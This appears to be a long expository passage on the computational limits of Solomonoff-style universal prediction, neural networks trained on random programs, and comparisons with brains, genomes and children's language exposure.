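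A learner may be able to learn a lot even when exact prediction is infeasible. Finzi and colleagues give the example of chaotic systems, whose exact state no observer with feasible computing power can predict far ahead. Such an observer can still learn how often different states occur. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, the cells form recognisable objects that move and interact in regular ways. A learner without enough computing power to simulate every cell can still learn how the objects behave.

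The patterns people already learn seem less likely to be cipher-like, because people have managed to learn them. Whether cipher-like patterns occur elsewhere in nature is an open question, and data alone may not settle it. If a learner finds a pattern in apparent noise, that part of the data was learnable. If it finds nothing, the noise could be truly random, or it could come from a fast process with an unknown key. If that process is a pseudorandom generator, no efficient test can tell the difference.

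## When Solomonoff-style prediction would be efficient

If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can extrapolate every sequence that a fast program generates. For the opposite case, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) proved in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that a polynomial-time version of Solomonoff induction would exist if computers could quickly recognise compressible strings. Computers probably can't do that, but the proof shows which step of Solomonoff's method is hard.

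### The assumption and the theorem

The assumption is that a fast randomised algorithm can recognise strings with low time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithm receives a string x, a length s and a time limit t. It must accept if some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. It must reject if no program of up to about s + c log t bits (where c is a constant) prints x, even with unlimited time. In all other cases, it may answer either way.

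In the theorem, the source is an unknown randomised program of s bits that prints m symbols of n bits each within t steps. The learner is given s, t and n, and it outputs a guess before each symbol. It is accurate at a position if, for every set of possible symbols, the probability that its guess is in the set is within ε of the probability that the true symbol is, given the history. It is allowed to be inaccurate at up to a fraction δ of the positions.

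If the recogniser exists, a single learner meets this standard for every such source in time polynomial in n, m, s, t, 1/ε and 1/δ. The sequence must have at least about s × n²/(ε⁶δ⁵) symbols, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A recogniser doesn't immediately give us a predictor. We could run it with different values of s to estimate the complexity of x0 and x1, then favour the simpler continuation, but the estimates may be wrong by c log t bits. For a million steps that is 20 bits even if c is 1, enough to change the odds by a factor of a million. In 1964, according to Hirahara and Nanashima, Solomonoff suggested limiting the running time of programs, but nobody knew whether a fast way to estimate complexity would make his method efficient.

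### Running random programs backwards

The learner can avoid calculating probabilities if it can sample continuations from nearly the right distribution. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) uses the same shortcut for a related learning problem.

The continuations come from the time-bounded universal distribution. To draw from it, we feed the reference machine t coin flips, stop it after t steps and take whatever it has printed. Q(x) is the probability of getting x. Q dominates every fast source just as M dominates every program, so a predictor based on Q loses at most about s bits more than a fast s-bit source does.

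Drawing a sample from Q is easy, but the learner needs one that begins with the data seen so far. If it kept drawing samples until one matched, a history of 1,000 fair coin flips would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin suggested a better procedure, which they called universal extrapolation. The reference machine quickly turns coin flips into a string. If no one-way functions exist, an algorithm can run the machine backwards, from the history to random coin flips that would have produced it. Running the machine forwards on those flips then gives the next symbol. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states their theorem as the ability to recover suitable coin flips from the output of any fast randomised program. Impagliazzo and Levin gave few details and no proof, but Hirahara and Nanashima supplied the details and a proof in *Learning in Pessiland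 via Inductive Inference* (2023).

### Computational depth

An algorithm that runs the machine backwards on typical outputs may still fail on rare ones, and the actual history may be very rare under Q. Hirahara and Nanashima identify the safe histories by their computational depth:

depth of x = log₂(1/Q(x)) − K(x).

The first term is roughly the length of the shortest fast description of x, and the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest description with no time limit. The depth is therefore the number of bits that unlimited time would save. A million ones have almost no depth because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin flips also have almost none, because no short program prints them. A string is deep if it has short programs but all of them are slow.

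Legg's proof provides an example, a sequence that inverts a very slow predictor's guesses. Its first 1,000 bits have a short but slow program. If that program is 200 bits long and every fast program has to store all 1,000 bits, the depth is about 800 bits.

The backwards procedure fails only on deep strings. Suppose the outputs on which it fails have a total probability of one in a million. We can describe any of them by its place among the failures, which takes about 20 fewer bits than describing it by its place among all outputs. Decoding such a description would take extremely long, but K(x) doesn't depend on decoding time. So every string on which the procedure fails has a depth of at least about 20, apart from terms of order log t. To handle every history of depth up to d, the procedure needs a failure rate of about 2⁻ᵈ, and its running time grows exponentially with d.

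Fast programs rarely produce deep strings. The probability that a fixed fast program produces a string deeper than k is at most of the order of t × 2⁻ᵏ. So if one-way functions don't exist, universal extrapolation works for nearly every source that a fast random process might choose. Hirahara and Nanashima suggest renaming Pessiland "Learnabilica", because weather forecasts there would be extremely precise. They add that an efficient version of Hutter's universal agent might still be impossible there, since the agent also has to solve optimisation problems.

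However, a short, fast program can still produce deep output. One example is a program that stores the 1,000 bits from Legg's sequence and prints them repeatedly. Its output has a depth of about 800, so universal extrapolation could need something like 2⁸⁰⁰ steps. In general, a source of s bits can give its output a depth of the order of s, in which case the procedure is no better than exhaustive search.

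### Splitting the history

Hirahara and Nanashima deal with every source by dividing the history into long blocks. While the learner predicts symbols in the current block, it gives the reference machine all the completed blocks as advice, which programs can consult like the oracle in oracle Solomonoff induction. The context, the string with which a sample must begin, contains only the symbols already seen in the current block, so the learner has to run the machine backwards only from a short recent string.

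In the example, the stored bits make the first copy deep. Once that copy is part of the advice, a short, fast program can predict the later blocks by copying it, so they have almost no depth.

The general proof combines two facts. First, a fast program cannot increase depth much, so the output of an s-bit source almost always has a total depth on the order of s. Second, the depths of the blocks, each measured given all the earlier blocks, add up to at most the total depth plus a term on the order of log t per block. Suppose the total depth is 1,000 bits, there are 50 blocks and t is about a million, so log₂ t is about 20. Ignoring constants, the average depth per block is then at most 1,000/50 + 20 = 40 bits, and at most a tenth of the blocks can have a depth of more than ten times that, or 400 bits.

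The second fact depends on a chain rule for compression, and the proof needs the recogniser for this step. Under the chain rule, describing the blocks one by one, each with the earlier ones as advice, takes hardly more bits than describing them all together. This is a standard theorem when there is no time limit, but it can fail when there is one. Suppose the first block is the product of two large primes and the second block contains the primes. A fast program can store the primes and multiply them, so describing the two blocks together takes few more bits than describing the primes alone. But describing the product on its own takes about that many bits, and no known fast program can then recover the primes without being given a large part of one of them.

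Hirahara and Nanashima prove the chain rule by using the recogniser to estimate each block's complexity. They choose k random sets of positions in the block and record, for each set, whether the block has an odd number of ones at those positions. If k is larger than the block's complexity, the list of sets and answers is compressible, since a program can calculate the answers from a short description of the block. The largest k for which the recogniser can't distinguish the list from coin flips is therefore a good estimate of the complexity. For m blocks, this proof gives an error term of the order of m log t, whereas extending earlier proofs would have given m² log t. With 50 blocks, the error falls from 50,000 bits to 1,000.

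### Why the predictions stay accurate

The learner no longer conditions on the whole history, so the usual regret bound doesn't apply directly. But the chain rule implies that, with b blocks, the predictor's expected log loss exceeds the source's by at most about s + b log t bits.

Moving the entire history into the advice would therefore be a mistake, because every symbol would be its own block and the bound would allow an extra loss of log t bits per symbol. Each block needs about log t/(ε²δ) symbols to make the average extra loss small.

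For a source of 1,000 bits with one-bit symbols, a million steps and ε = δ = 0.1, this gives 50 blocks of 20,000 bits. Ignoring constants, the extra loss is at most 1,000 + 50 × 20 = 2,000 bits, or 0.002 bits per prediction. So at most a tenth of the predictions have an expected extra loss above 0.02 bits. For the rest, a standard inequality implies that the learner's probabilities are within about 0.083 of the true ones.

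### A million observations or a hundred trillion

This version of the learner uses about as little data as the guarantee for unlimited time requires, but it must be given the length of the sequence in advance. Its running time is also t raised to a power on the order of 1/δ, because the deepest tenth of the blocks may be ten times as deep as the average. If the power were exactly 1/δ, the learner would take 10⁶⁰ steps in the example.

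The fully polynomial version at first allows prediction to fail on one block in four. It merges neighbouring blocks on which prediction worked, which leaves about half as many blocks, and then repeats this on the merged ones. After four rounds, at most about a sixteenth of the original number remain, so fewer than a tenth of the original blocks can have failed in every round. The learner combines the predictors from all the rounds. It can't compute depth, so it judges a block by whether the predictor gave it about as much probability as the block's estimated complexity warrants.

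This repair greatly increases the amount of data required. The table gives the requirements for the same example, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| | Observations | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Proven, fully polynomial | 10¹⁴ | polynomial in t, 1/ε and 1/δ |
| Proven, if the length is known in advance | 10⁶ | t to a power of the order of 1/δ |
| Hoped for | 10⁶ | polynomial in t, 1/ε and 1/δ |
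| Minimum for any learner | about 10⁵ | unlimited |

Learning a source whose program fits in 125 bytes takes 12.5 terabytes of data under the first row. It would take 125 kilobytes under the third row, which Goldberg and colleagues list as an open problem. Hirahara and Nanashima have already solved this problem for independent samples. They showed that if NP problems are easy on typical inputs, about 330,000 samples are enough to learn a distribution with a 1,000-bit sampler to the same accuracy in polynomial time.

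The amount of data also affects the running time. A source that prints the 10¹⁴ bits in the first row runs for at least 10¹⁴ steps. Even if the learner needed only t² steps per prediction, a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 300 years to predict one bit.

### A learner that needs no assumption

Hirahara and Nanashima also describe a simpler learner that, by a lenient standard, provably does as well as any other efficient learner. It too uses completed blocks as advice, but its blocks have a fixed length. It runs random programs until one prints something that begins with the unfinished block, then predicts that program's next bit. Each program may run for at most n^c steps, where n is the length of the data and c is a constant chosen by the designer.

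Suppose that, for every fixed error rate above zero, some polynomial-time algorithm can predict a source's bits with that error rate. Then this learner can do the same for a suitable choice of c. These are exactly the sources whose data fast programs can compress, block by block, to nearly the theoretical minimum. For each c, Putnam's argument still constructs a sequence that the learner fails to predict, but the learner can predict that sequence with a larger c.

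If "efficient" means polynomial-time, we can already write down a short learner that predicts whatever any efficient learner can predict bit by bit. It resembles Levin search and is useless for a similar reason. For an error rate of 0.1, the proof requires blocks of more than 10,000 bits, so a single prediction might take 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ attempts. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that the learner may be too slow in practice. They also leave open whether the result extends from single bits to long symbols.

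### Why the assumption is probably false

The recogniser would break every pseudorandom generator. Suppose a generator quickly stretches a 1,000-bit key into a million bits. Each output then has a short, fast program made up of the key and the generator's code. A million coin flips almost never have a program shorter than 999,000 bits, so the recogniser could distinguish them from the generator's output. Pseudorandom generators can be built from any one-way function, so the recogniser can't exist if one-way functions do.

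Finding a short program would be even harder than recognising that one exists. *The program is still there* (2026) shows that if one-way functions exist, some million-bit strings have fast programs of about 1,000 bits, but no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding even a 500,000-bit fast program for them. Hirahara and Nanashima's learner doesn't have to find the source's program because it only draws samples.

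The assumption could be false even if one-way functions don't exist. *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) gives the exact form of a theorem by Liu and Pass. One-way functions exist if and only if every fast randomised algorithm for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity errs on random strings of n bits with a probability of at least 1/p(n), for some polynomial p. So if one-way functions don't exist, a fast algorithm could find the complexity of most random strings, but it might give wrong answers for the others with no sign that they are wrong. The recogniser is equivalent to an algorithm that may decline to answer in a few cases but is never wrong. Nobody knows how to turn an algorithm that is sometimes wrong in this way into one that is never wrong but may decline to answer.

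### Compression and NP

If P equals NP, the recogniser exists, and a fast algorithm can also find the shortest fast program for a string, one bit at a time. But the recogniser doesn't require P to equal NP, since Hirahara had already proved that it exists in Heuristica, where NP problems are easy on typical inputs but not on all of them.

It is not known whether, conversely, a recogniser for compressible strings would make every NP problem easy. That would rule out Heuristica, because if NP problems were easy on typical inputs, we could build the recogniser and use it to make them easy on all inputs. In 2006 Bogdanov and Trevisan found a serious obstacle to a common type of proof, which fixes all its questions to the assumed algorithm in advance. Hirahara and Nanashima think arguments like their proof of the chain rule may avoid this obstacle, because later questions in that proof depend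 on earlier answers.

Their theorem also makes it harder to prove that learning is as hard as NP. Such a proof would show that efficient extrapolation implies every NP problem is easy, which would again rule out Heuristica and so settle a major open problem.

A recogniser already exists, and has produced a learner, for the narrower class of small circuits with a fixed number of layers whose gates may also count their inputs modulo a fixed prime. The recogniser came from 1980s proofs that such circuits cannot compute certain functions. These proofs also provided a fast test that distinguishes the circuits' complete output tables from random tables. In 2016 Carmosino, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova turned that test into a learning algorithm. The algorithm must choose inputs and ask for their labels, and it runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster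 than exponential. Goldberg and colleagues report that this is still the only known way to learn the class, and that nobody knows whether random examples could replace the chosen inputs without making the running time exponential.

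## Neural networks trained to approximate Solomonoff induction

Levin search starts from scratch on every new problem, whereas a neural network can do most of the computation in advance. Researchers run millions of random programs, train a network to predict their output, and then use the trained network on new sequences without further search. Training takes a lot of computation, but each prediction afterwards takes a fixed and fairly small amount.

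### Why log loss leads to a mixture

A neural network calculates probabilities for the next symbol from the symbols so far, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training presents one sequence after another and changes the parameters slightly each time to reduce the log loss. Training therefore favors the weighted mixture of all the sources, which is the predictor with the lowest average loss, even though nobody tells the network which program produced a sequence or programs Bayes's rule into it.

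The mixture of three hypotheses from the beginning illustrates why. Suppose the training data consist of 1,600 coin-flip sequences, 800 all-zero sequences and 400 alternating sequences, in proportion to the three weights. About 100 of the coin-flip sequences begin with 0101 by chance, and so do all 400 alternating ones. Of these 500 sequences, about 450 continue with a 0. A predictor therefore does best after 0101 if it gives 0 a probability of 0.9, the same probability as in the mixture. Its average loss on that bit is then 0.47 bits. A probability of 0.99 would raise the loss to 0.68 bits, and 0.5 would raise it to one bit.

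The same holds for any history and any collection of sources. If coin flips determine the programs, the best predictor is the universal prior, apart from the limits that training puts on program length and running time. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the predictions still adapt to each new sequence as more of it arrives, which is called in-context learning.

There are only 16 possible four-bit histories, so a network could memorise the frequencies. In longer sequences, almost every history is new. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no-free-lunch argument applies here too. Fitting the outputs of random programs perfectly doesn't determine the network's predictions for unseen histories, so if it generalises well, its own inductive bias must be part of the reason.

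### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues were the first to train networks on such data, in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). Their programs use BrainPhoque, a minimal language with seven instructions, any string of which is a valid program. Each program ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The researchers trained five types of network in three sizes, including transformers and LSTMs (an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory). Each network was trained on 64 million sequences.

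Since nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for random programs, they also ran a test with a known answer. They generated sequences from random suffix trees, for which context-tree weighting calculates the exact mixture over trees. On sequences of the training length, the largest transformer matched the performance of context-tree weighting, and the largest LSTM nearly did. The networks learned to predict this well from training on log loss alone, without having the calculation over trees built in. They may arrive at their predictions by a different calculation.

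For the random programs, Grau-Moya and colleagues used a rougher standard. They deleted redundant instructions from the program behind each sequence, then used the shortened program to calculate an upper bound on the ideal mixture's log loss. All the networks had a loss below this bound, which is possible because many other programs print the same output and add to its probability. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

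They then tested these networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers transferred best, but the gain in accuracy was small. Transformers also failed on suffix-tree sequences four times as long as those in training, while LSTMs did better. This is a serious departure from Solomonoff induction, whose guarantee covers sequences of any length.

A fixed network also does only a fixed amount of computation per symbol. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a straightforward imitation of a program that runs for 1,000 steps would need about 1,000 layers, and their largest transformer has six. Some computations have shortcuts that need fewer layers. For example, a transformer can reproduce T steps of any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, with a number of layers proportional to log T. But if one-way functions exist, not every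 computation can have a shortcut.

### Choosing better programs

Random training data, like exhaustive search, cover only short programs. If all seven instructions were equally likely, a particular nine-instruction program would appear once or twice among 64 million programs, while a particular 15-instruction program would have about a 1 in 74,000 chance of appearing. The network therefore has to generalise from the programs it has seen, or researchers have to choose better training programs.

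Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that program instructions can be drawn from almost any computable distribution, as long as every finite program has positive probability and infinite programs have probability zero. The resulting prior is still universal, but on a different reference machine. One such change of distribution made interesting programs 137 times as common.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) took the next step in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* by letting a second network choose the programs. Both networks are transformers that start with random parameters. The generator writes programs in a language much like BrainPhoque, and the learner trains on the bytes those programs print.

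Cowsik and colleagues give the generator a high reward when a program's output would cause a large change in the learner's parameters, along the same line as their overall change since the halfway point of training so far. Output that the learner already predicts well causes almost no change, and random bytes should cause changes in unrelated directions. Simply rewarding output that is hard to predict fails, because a program can produce such output by printing random bytes. The generator also loses reward for moving too far from a fixed distribution that favours short programs.

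The generator had found programs for powers of three by round 256 and for the Fibonacci sequence by round 512, with all numbers reduced to single bytes. Neither kind of program appeared among 164 million drawn from the fixed distribution, and Cowsik and colleagues calculate that finding one by sampling from that distribution would take more than 53,000 rounds on average.

They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music and DNA, with no training on any natural data. The loss fell predictably as they spent more computation on self-play, following

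loss = floor + A × computation^(−b),

where they fitted the floor, A and b separately for each kind of data. A larger b means that the loss approaches its floor faster. The table compares their values with published ones for networks trained directly on the same kind of data.

| Data | b with self-play | b with direct training |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 |
| Small colour images | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 |
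| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| C source code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 |

With b = 0.123, ten times as much computation removes about a quarter of the loss above the floor, and removing half takes about 280 times as much. A higher b doesn't mean better predictions, because the floor is higher than with direct training. This is because a network can't learn facts about the world, such as the spelling of English words, from self-play. The estimates of b are also fragile, since two ways of arranging the bytes of the same images gave 0.145 and 0.066. Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, so those two tests are not completely independent.

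The in-context results are easier to interpret. After enough examples, the learner almost always reversed strings, simulated a stack and looked up paired items correctly. On addition, it first guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones. After about four examples it began to get the four low-order bits of the sum right, and by eight examples the four high-order bits too. Networks trained on the fixed distribution showed little sign of such learning. Networks trained on random grammars did better than self-play on text and code, but much worse on images, music and speech.

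Self-play also made later training converge sooner. A network that started with the self-play parameters needed 320 million tokens (here, bytes) of sound recordings to converge, compared with 496 million from a random start. For images the figures were 421 million and 588 million. By the end of training, most of the difference in loss had disappeared, and the comparison leaves out the computation spent on self-play.

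All these networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, and it is not yet known whether the results hold for larger ones. The results give some support to the idea that a short learning algorithm can discover useful structure by itself. The code for two small transformers, an interpreter and a reward rule is far shorter than a library of hand-written skills, although people found that reward rule by trying several.

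The comparison with the fixed distribution also supports one of Sterkenburg's doubts. Without the limits on length and running time, both ways of choosing programs would lead to universal predictors, by Grau-Moya and colleagues' theorem. Yet one works much better than the other on natural data. The difference comes from which programs each method makes more likely, not from universality.

Another approach, the minimum description length principle, selects the single hypothesis that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data when encoded with its help. Peter Shaw and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to approximate this principle, according to Ebtekar and colleagues. In theory the mixture has the stronger guarantee, because the error bound is exponentially larger for a learner that follows one hypothesis at a time.

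### When the network is only close to the ideal

The argument from frequencies assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss, which real training doesn't. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask what guarantee still holds if a network's total log loss over a sequence is, on average, η bits higher than the ideal mixture's. They measure error as the sum of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities.

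If we pick sources at random in proportion to their weights, the expected extra error is at most η ln 2, or about 0.007 for η = 0.01. But the error on a single source can be much larger, on the order of η × 2ᴷ if the source's shortest program has K bits. For η = 0.01 and K = 30, that is about ten million, up to a constant factor, whereas the ideal predictor's error on the same source is at most about 21 plus a constant. Li and Teng prove that the error reaches this order for infinitely many sources.

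Their construction uses a source that prints one particular string of 30 random-looking bits and then zeros forever. It alters the ideal mixture only after this string, giving each of the next N bits a probability of 1/2. About one training sequence in a billion begins with the string, and on those sequences the change adds at most one bit of log loss per prediction. The average loss per sequence therefore rises by at most N/2³⁰ bits. If the allowance is 0.01 bits, N can be about 10.7 million.

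When we test the network on the password source, every sequence begins with the password. The network then treats more than ten million zeros in a row as coin flips, and each one adds 1/2 to the squared error. The average over all sources hardly changes, because this error of about five million has a weight of one in a billion and adds only about 0.005.

Li and Teng say they used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked and revised. The password argument is short enough for readers to check themselves.

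Real networks are usually trained on sequences of limited length, so a single error can't continue for ten million predictions. But η is also likely to be much larger than 0.01. If a network's log loss is only a thousandth of a bit per prediction above the ideal, η is about 4 over 4,096 predictions. For any source with a program longer than about 11 bits, Li and Teng's bound then exceeds the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing. The network may still predict such sources well, but its low average loss isn't evidence that it does.

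One remedy is to train more on the sources that matter. If a family of sources makes up 1% of the training data and η is 0.01, the average extra error on that family, compared with the ideal mixture for that family alone, is at most about 9. This holds no matter how rare the family was originally. Li and Teng see this result as a reason to combine real data with data from random programs, and to keep some of the old data when training a network for a new purpose.

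Approximation also makes the choice of reference machine more important. If two machines can simulate each other with 100-bit interpreters, switching between them adds at most 100 bits to the ideal predictor's total loss. For a network trained on one machine's programs and tested on the other's, the bound on average error includes a term of 4¹⁰⁰ × η, and 4¹⁰⁰ is about 10⁶⁰. The actual error may be far smaller, but the argument that the choice of machine hardly matters in the long run no longer applies to real networks.

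A network could predict the output of random programs almost ideally on average without breaking any ciphers, because random programs rarely run ciphers. If a cipher's code takes 5,000 bits, only about one random program in 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ runs it, counting all possible keys. A network that treated a trillion bits of the cipher's output as coin flips would add less than 10⁻¹⁴⁹⁰ bits to its average loss. Cryptography does, however, rule out a network that is nearly ideal on every source.

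### Whether ordinary networks favour short programs

If neural networks already favour simple patterns before training, this could explain how they generalise from so few of the possible histories. Ebtekar and colleagues object to the common explanation that networks work because they can approximate any function, since histograms can do this too. An explanation needs to show why, among all the functions that fit the training data, networks tend to find one that also fits new data.

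The experiment by Mingard and colleagues with random parameters is some evidence of such a preference. In 2024, Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved a related result, that in a wide network, functions that a much narrower network could also compute take up a disproportionately large share of the possible parameter settings.

A small calculation makes this plausible. Suppose each parameter can take 16 values, and a network computes some function whenever 100 particular parameters have the right values, regardless of the rest. A random setting then computes that function with a probability of at least 16⁻¹⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, even if the network has a billion parameters. A combination that requires particular values for 200 parameters contributes only 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ to its function's probability. Each additional parameter that has to be right divides the contribution by 16, much as each extra bit of program length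 halves a program's weight in the universal prior.

Practical training doesn't draw parameters at random until some fit the data, so a preference among random settings might not carry over to trained networks. Ebtekar and colleagues cite experiments in which random search found networks that generalise well, which suggests that the preference matters. They also cite a 2026 paper by Arthur Jacot on residual networks, a common type in which each layer adds a correction to its input. It shows that, under certain assumptions, one measure of the size of the parameters is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is not yet clear whether practical training keeps that measure small.

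Even if these results extend to ordinary training, they point to a bias towards small circuits, whereas Solomonoff's bias is towards short programs. A small circuit is always fast, but a short program may run for billions of steps and need an enormous circuit to reproduce it. A network biased towards small circuits would therefore be closer to a speed prior than to the universal prior, which would help efficiency but limit generality. Sterkenburg's question of why this particular bias suits the data that people care about also remains open.

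### From toy networks to language models

Large language models also train on log loss, so the argument from frequencies applies to them. The best possible language model would be a mixture of the sources that produced its training text, with each source weighted according to how much text it contributed. A forum with a million posts would get more weight than one with a thousand, regardless of which has the shorter program. Log loss by itself therefore explains why a language model might behave like a Bayesian mixture, but not why that mixture should resemble Solomonoff's.

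Ebtekar and colleagues report that several researchers have compared in-context learning in language models to Bayesian inference, and some to Solomonoff induction. Grau-Moya and colleagues say one could argue that it roughly approximates Solomonoff induction. They also see an advantage in training on human text, because it matches the tasks people want done, while the output of random programs may not. So far the comparison with Solomonoff induction is mostly an analogy. In-context learning shows that a model adapts to new data, but a Bayesian mixture with weights quite different from Solomonoff's would also adapt.

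Another common argument for the comparison is based on compression. Any predictor can be used to compress data to about as many bits as its total log loss, by giving likely symbols short codes. If a language model has a log loss of one bit per byte on some text, it can compress that text to an eighth of its size. In 2024 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, nearly the same group that trained networks on random programs, published *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Ebtekar and colleagues list it among recent work that attributes the success of practical networks to a bias towards simplicity.

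However, whoever decompresses the file also needs the model. A model with ten billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 20 gigabytes. If it compresses text to an eighth of its size, it saves space overall only when there are more than about 23 gigabytes of text. A model that compresses a small file extremely well may therefore do so because of information already in its parameters.

The sender can transmit the short training program instead of the parameters, and the receiver can train an identical model on the text decoded so far. The total message length is then the length of the training program plus the log loss that the model accumulates while it learns. This is a fairer comparison with Solomonoff induction, which also starts without data and whose early mistakes also count toward its total loss. By this measure, a model that needs a trillion words to become good at prediction accumulates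 a large loss early in training, however well it predicts at the end.

Li and Teng suggest that their theorems help explain why language models can do well on average and still fail badly on rare tasks. That is plausible, but nobody can yet check it directly, because η is unknown for natural text. A network's total loss is the unavoidable loss of the ideal mixture plus η. Researchers can calculate η for suffix trees, because context-tree weighting gives the ideal mixture's loss, but for natural text they can measure only the total.

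## What brains and current AI systems show

Brains and trained neural networks are the only systems we know of that learn a wide range of skills on real hardware. They show only that some algorithm can practically learn the kinds of patterns they have learned. Human brains are all roughly the same size, so we can't learn from them how the computation needed for learning grows as patterns become more complex, which is what the results from cryptography are about.

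### The length of a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* gives nearly the same limit and calls it implausible that every position in the genome matters to the brain.

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that a genome can't list every connection in a large brain. He assumes 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so the whole list takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

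The genome's capacity of 775 megabytes puts a fairly firm limit on the length of the algorithm a person is born with, though strictly the cell machinery that reads the genome should be counted too. That capacity is enough for about a thousand long novels, so the limit leaves room for both a simple core and a large collection of tools.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much skill can pass through such a narrow channel. They trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. Much smaller networks, with about 2,000 parameters in all, served as its genome. These small networks calculated the strength of the connection between any two neurons from the neurons' labels. The researchers alternated between training the large network on digits and training the small ones to reproduce its connections.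 A digit network built entirely from the resulting genome recognised 94% of new digits without any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. On small colour photographs, a genome 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

The inherited connections didn't make these networks learn faster. On the photographs, their accuracy followed the same curve as that of networks with random connections, but started further along it. The digit genome also gave no advantage in learning to recognise clothes. A compact genome can therefore carry ready-made skills, so its small size doesn't show that it encodes a general learning algorithm.

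Some animals clearly inherit such skills. Zador describes deer mice that dig burrows in the style of their own species even when mothers of another species raise them. But as Byrnes argues, people also learn things evolution never prepared them for. This is better evidence of a general learner than the size of the genome. Zador thinks that human intelligence is "not general at all", and that only a machine structured like a brain could match it. The second claim looks doubtful now, since language models share little of the brain's structure yet do well at much of the language and reasoning that he said artificial networks could not approach.

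### The computation in a lifetime

Brains also seem to need less computation than the largest AI training runs, although nobody knows how many operations a brain performs. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of estimating the number. One models the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Another scales up from parts of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy consumption and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

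Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a twenty-year upbringing at that rate would take about 6 × 10²³ operations. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 800 times as many.

Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible, which would put the factor between 80,000 and 8 instead of at 800. He thinks the probability that the brain needs more than 10²¹ is below 10%. At 10²¹, the upbringing would take over 1,000 times as much computation as training Grok 4. It takes less computation than Grok 4 did if the brain needs fewer than about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is probable on his estimates but far from certain. He stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

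The comparison has other weaknesses. A language model learns far more facts than any 20-year-old but can't do some things a 20-year-old can, such as cook a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. Carlsmith's estimate is also for the computation needed to perform tasks, and training an artificial system takes much more computation than running it. One image-recognition network he mentions needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Brains learn while they work, so the estimate for an upbringing is fair only if 10¹⁵ operations a second also cover the processes that change the brain's connections.

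The most common objection is that the estimate leaves out evolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used estimates for both lifetime learning and evolution to forecast how much computation advanced AI would need. According to Epoch AI, her "lifetime anchor" is the computation a brain performs while it matures, and her "evolution anchor" is all the computation that evolution has performed since the first neurons. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, says she assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm. Her total is about 10⁴¹ operations. *Revisiting the evolution anchor* uses the energy that animals consume to calculate that the total was at most 2 × 10⁴⁰. If these figures are roughly right, evolution took between 40 trillion and 200 trillion times as much computation as Grok 4's training run.

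The amount of computation evolution's search took is not an argument against the existence of an efficient learner, because running an algorithm doesn't require repeating the search that found it. Anything evolution discovered also had to fit in the genome, so the 775 megabytes already include it. That amount of computation matters to people who hope to find such an algorithm, since they may need a better search than evolution's or hints from the brain.

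Evolution did much better than an exhaustive search would have. With 10⁴¹ operations, such a search could try only all programs of up to about 136 bits, even at one operation per program. If only a millionth of the genome mattered to the brain, that would still be about 6,200 bits. Evolution must have found the design through many intermediate steps, each of which left the animal able to survive. This somewhat supports the assumption that gradual search can produce complex skills and learners.

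### Words heard and words read

Children need far fewer words to learn language than language models do. A typical working-class American child hears about 6.5 million words a year, according to *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, which adds up to about 130 million by age 20. Language models learn from billions or trillions of words, as *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* points out. At the child's rate, hearing a trillion words would take about 150,000 years. The gap is probably growing, because training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

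At six characters a word, including the space, 130 million words take up 780 megabytes, almost exactly the capacity of the genome. Both figures are upper limits, since text compresses well and much of the genome may not matter to the brain. Even so, heredity and language both seem to contribute more than a negligible amount to what a person knows.

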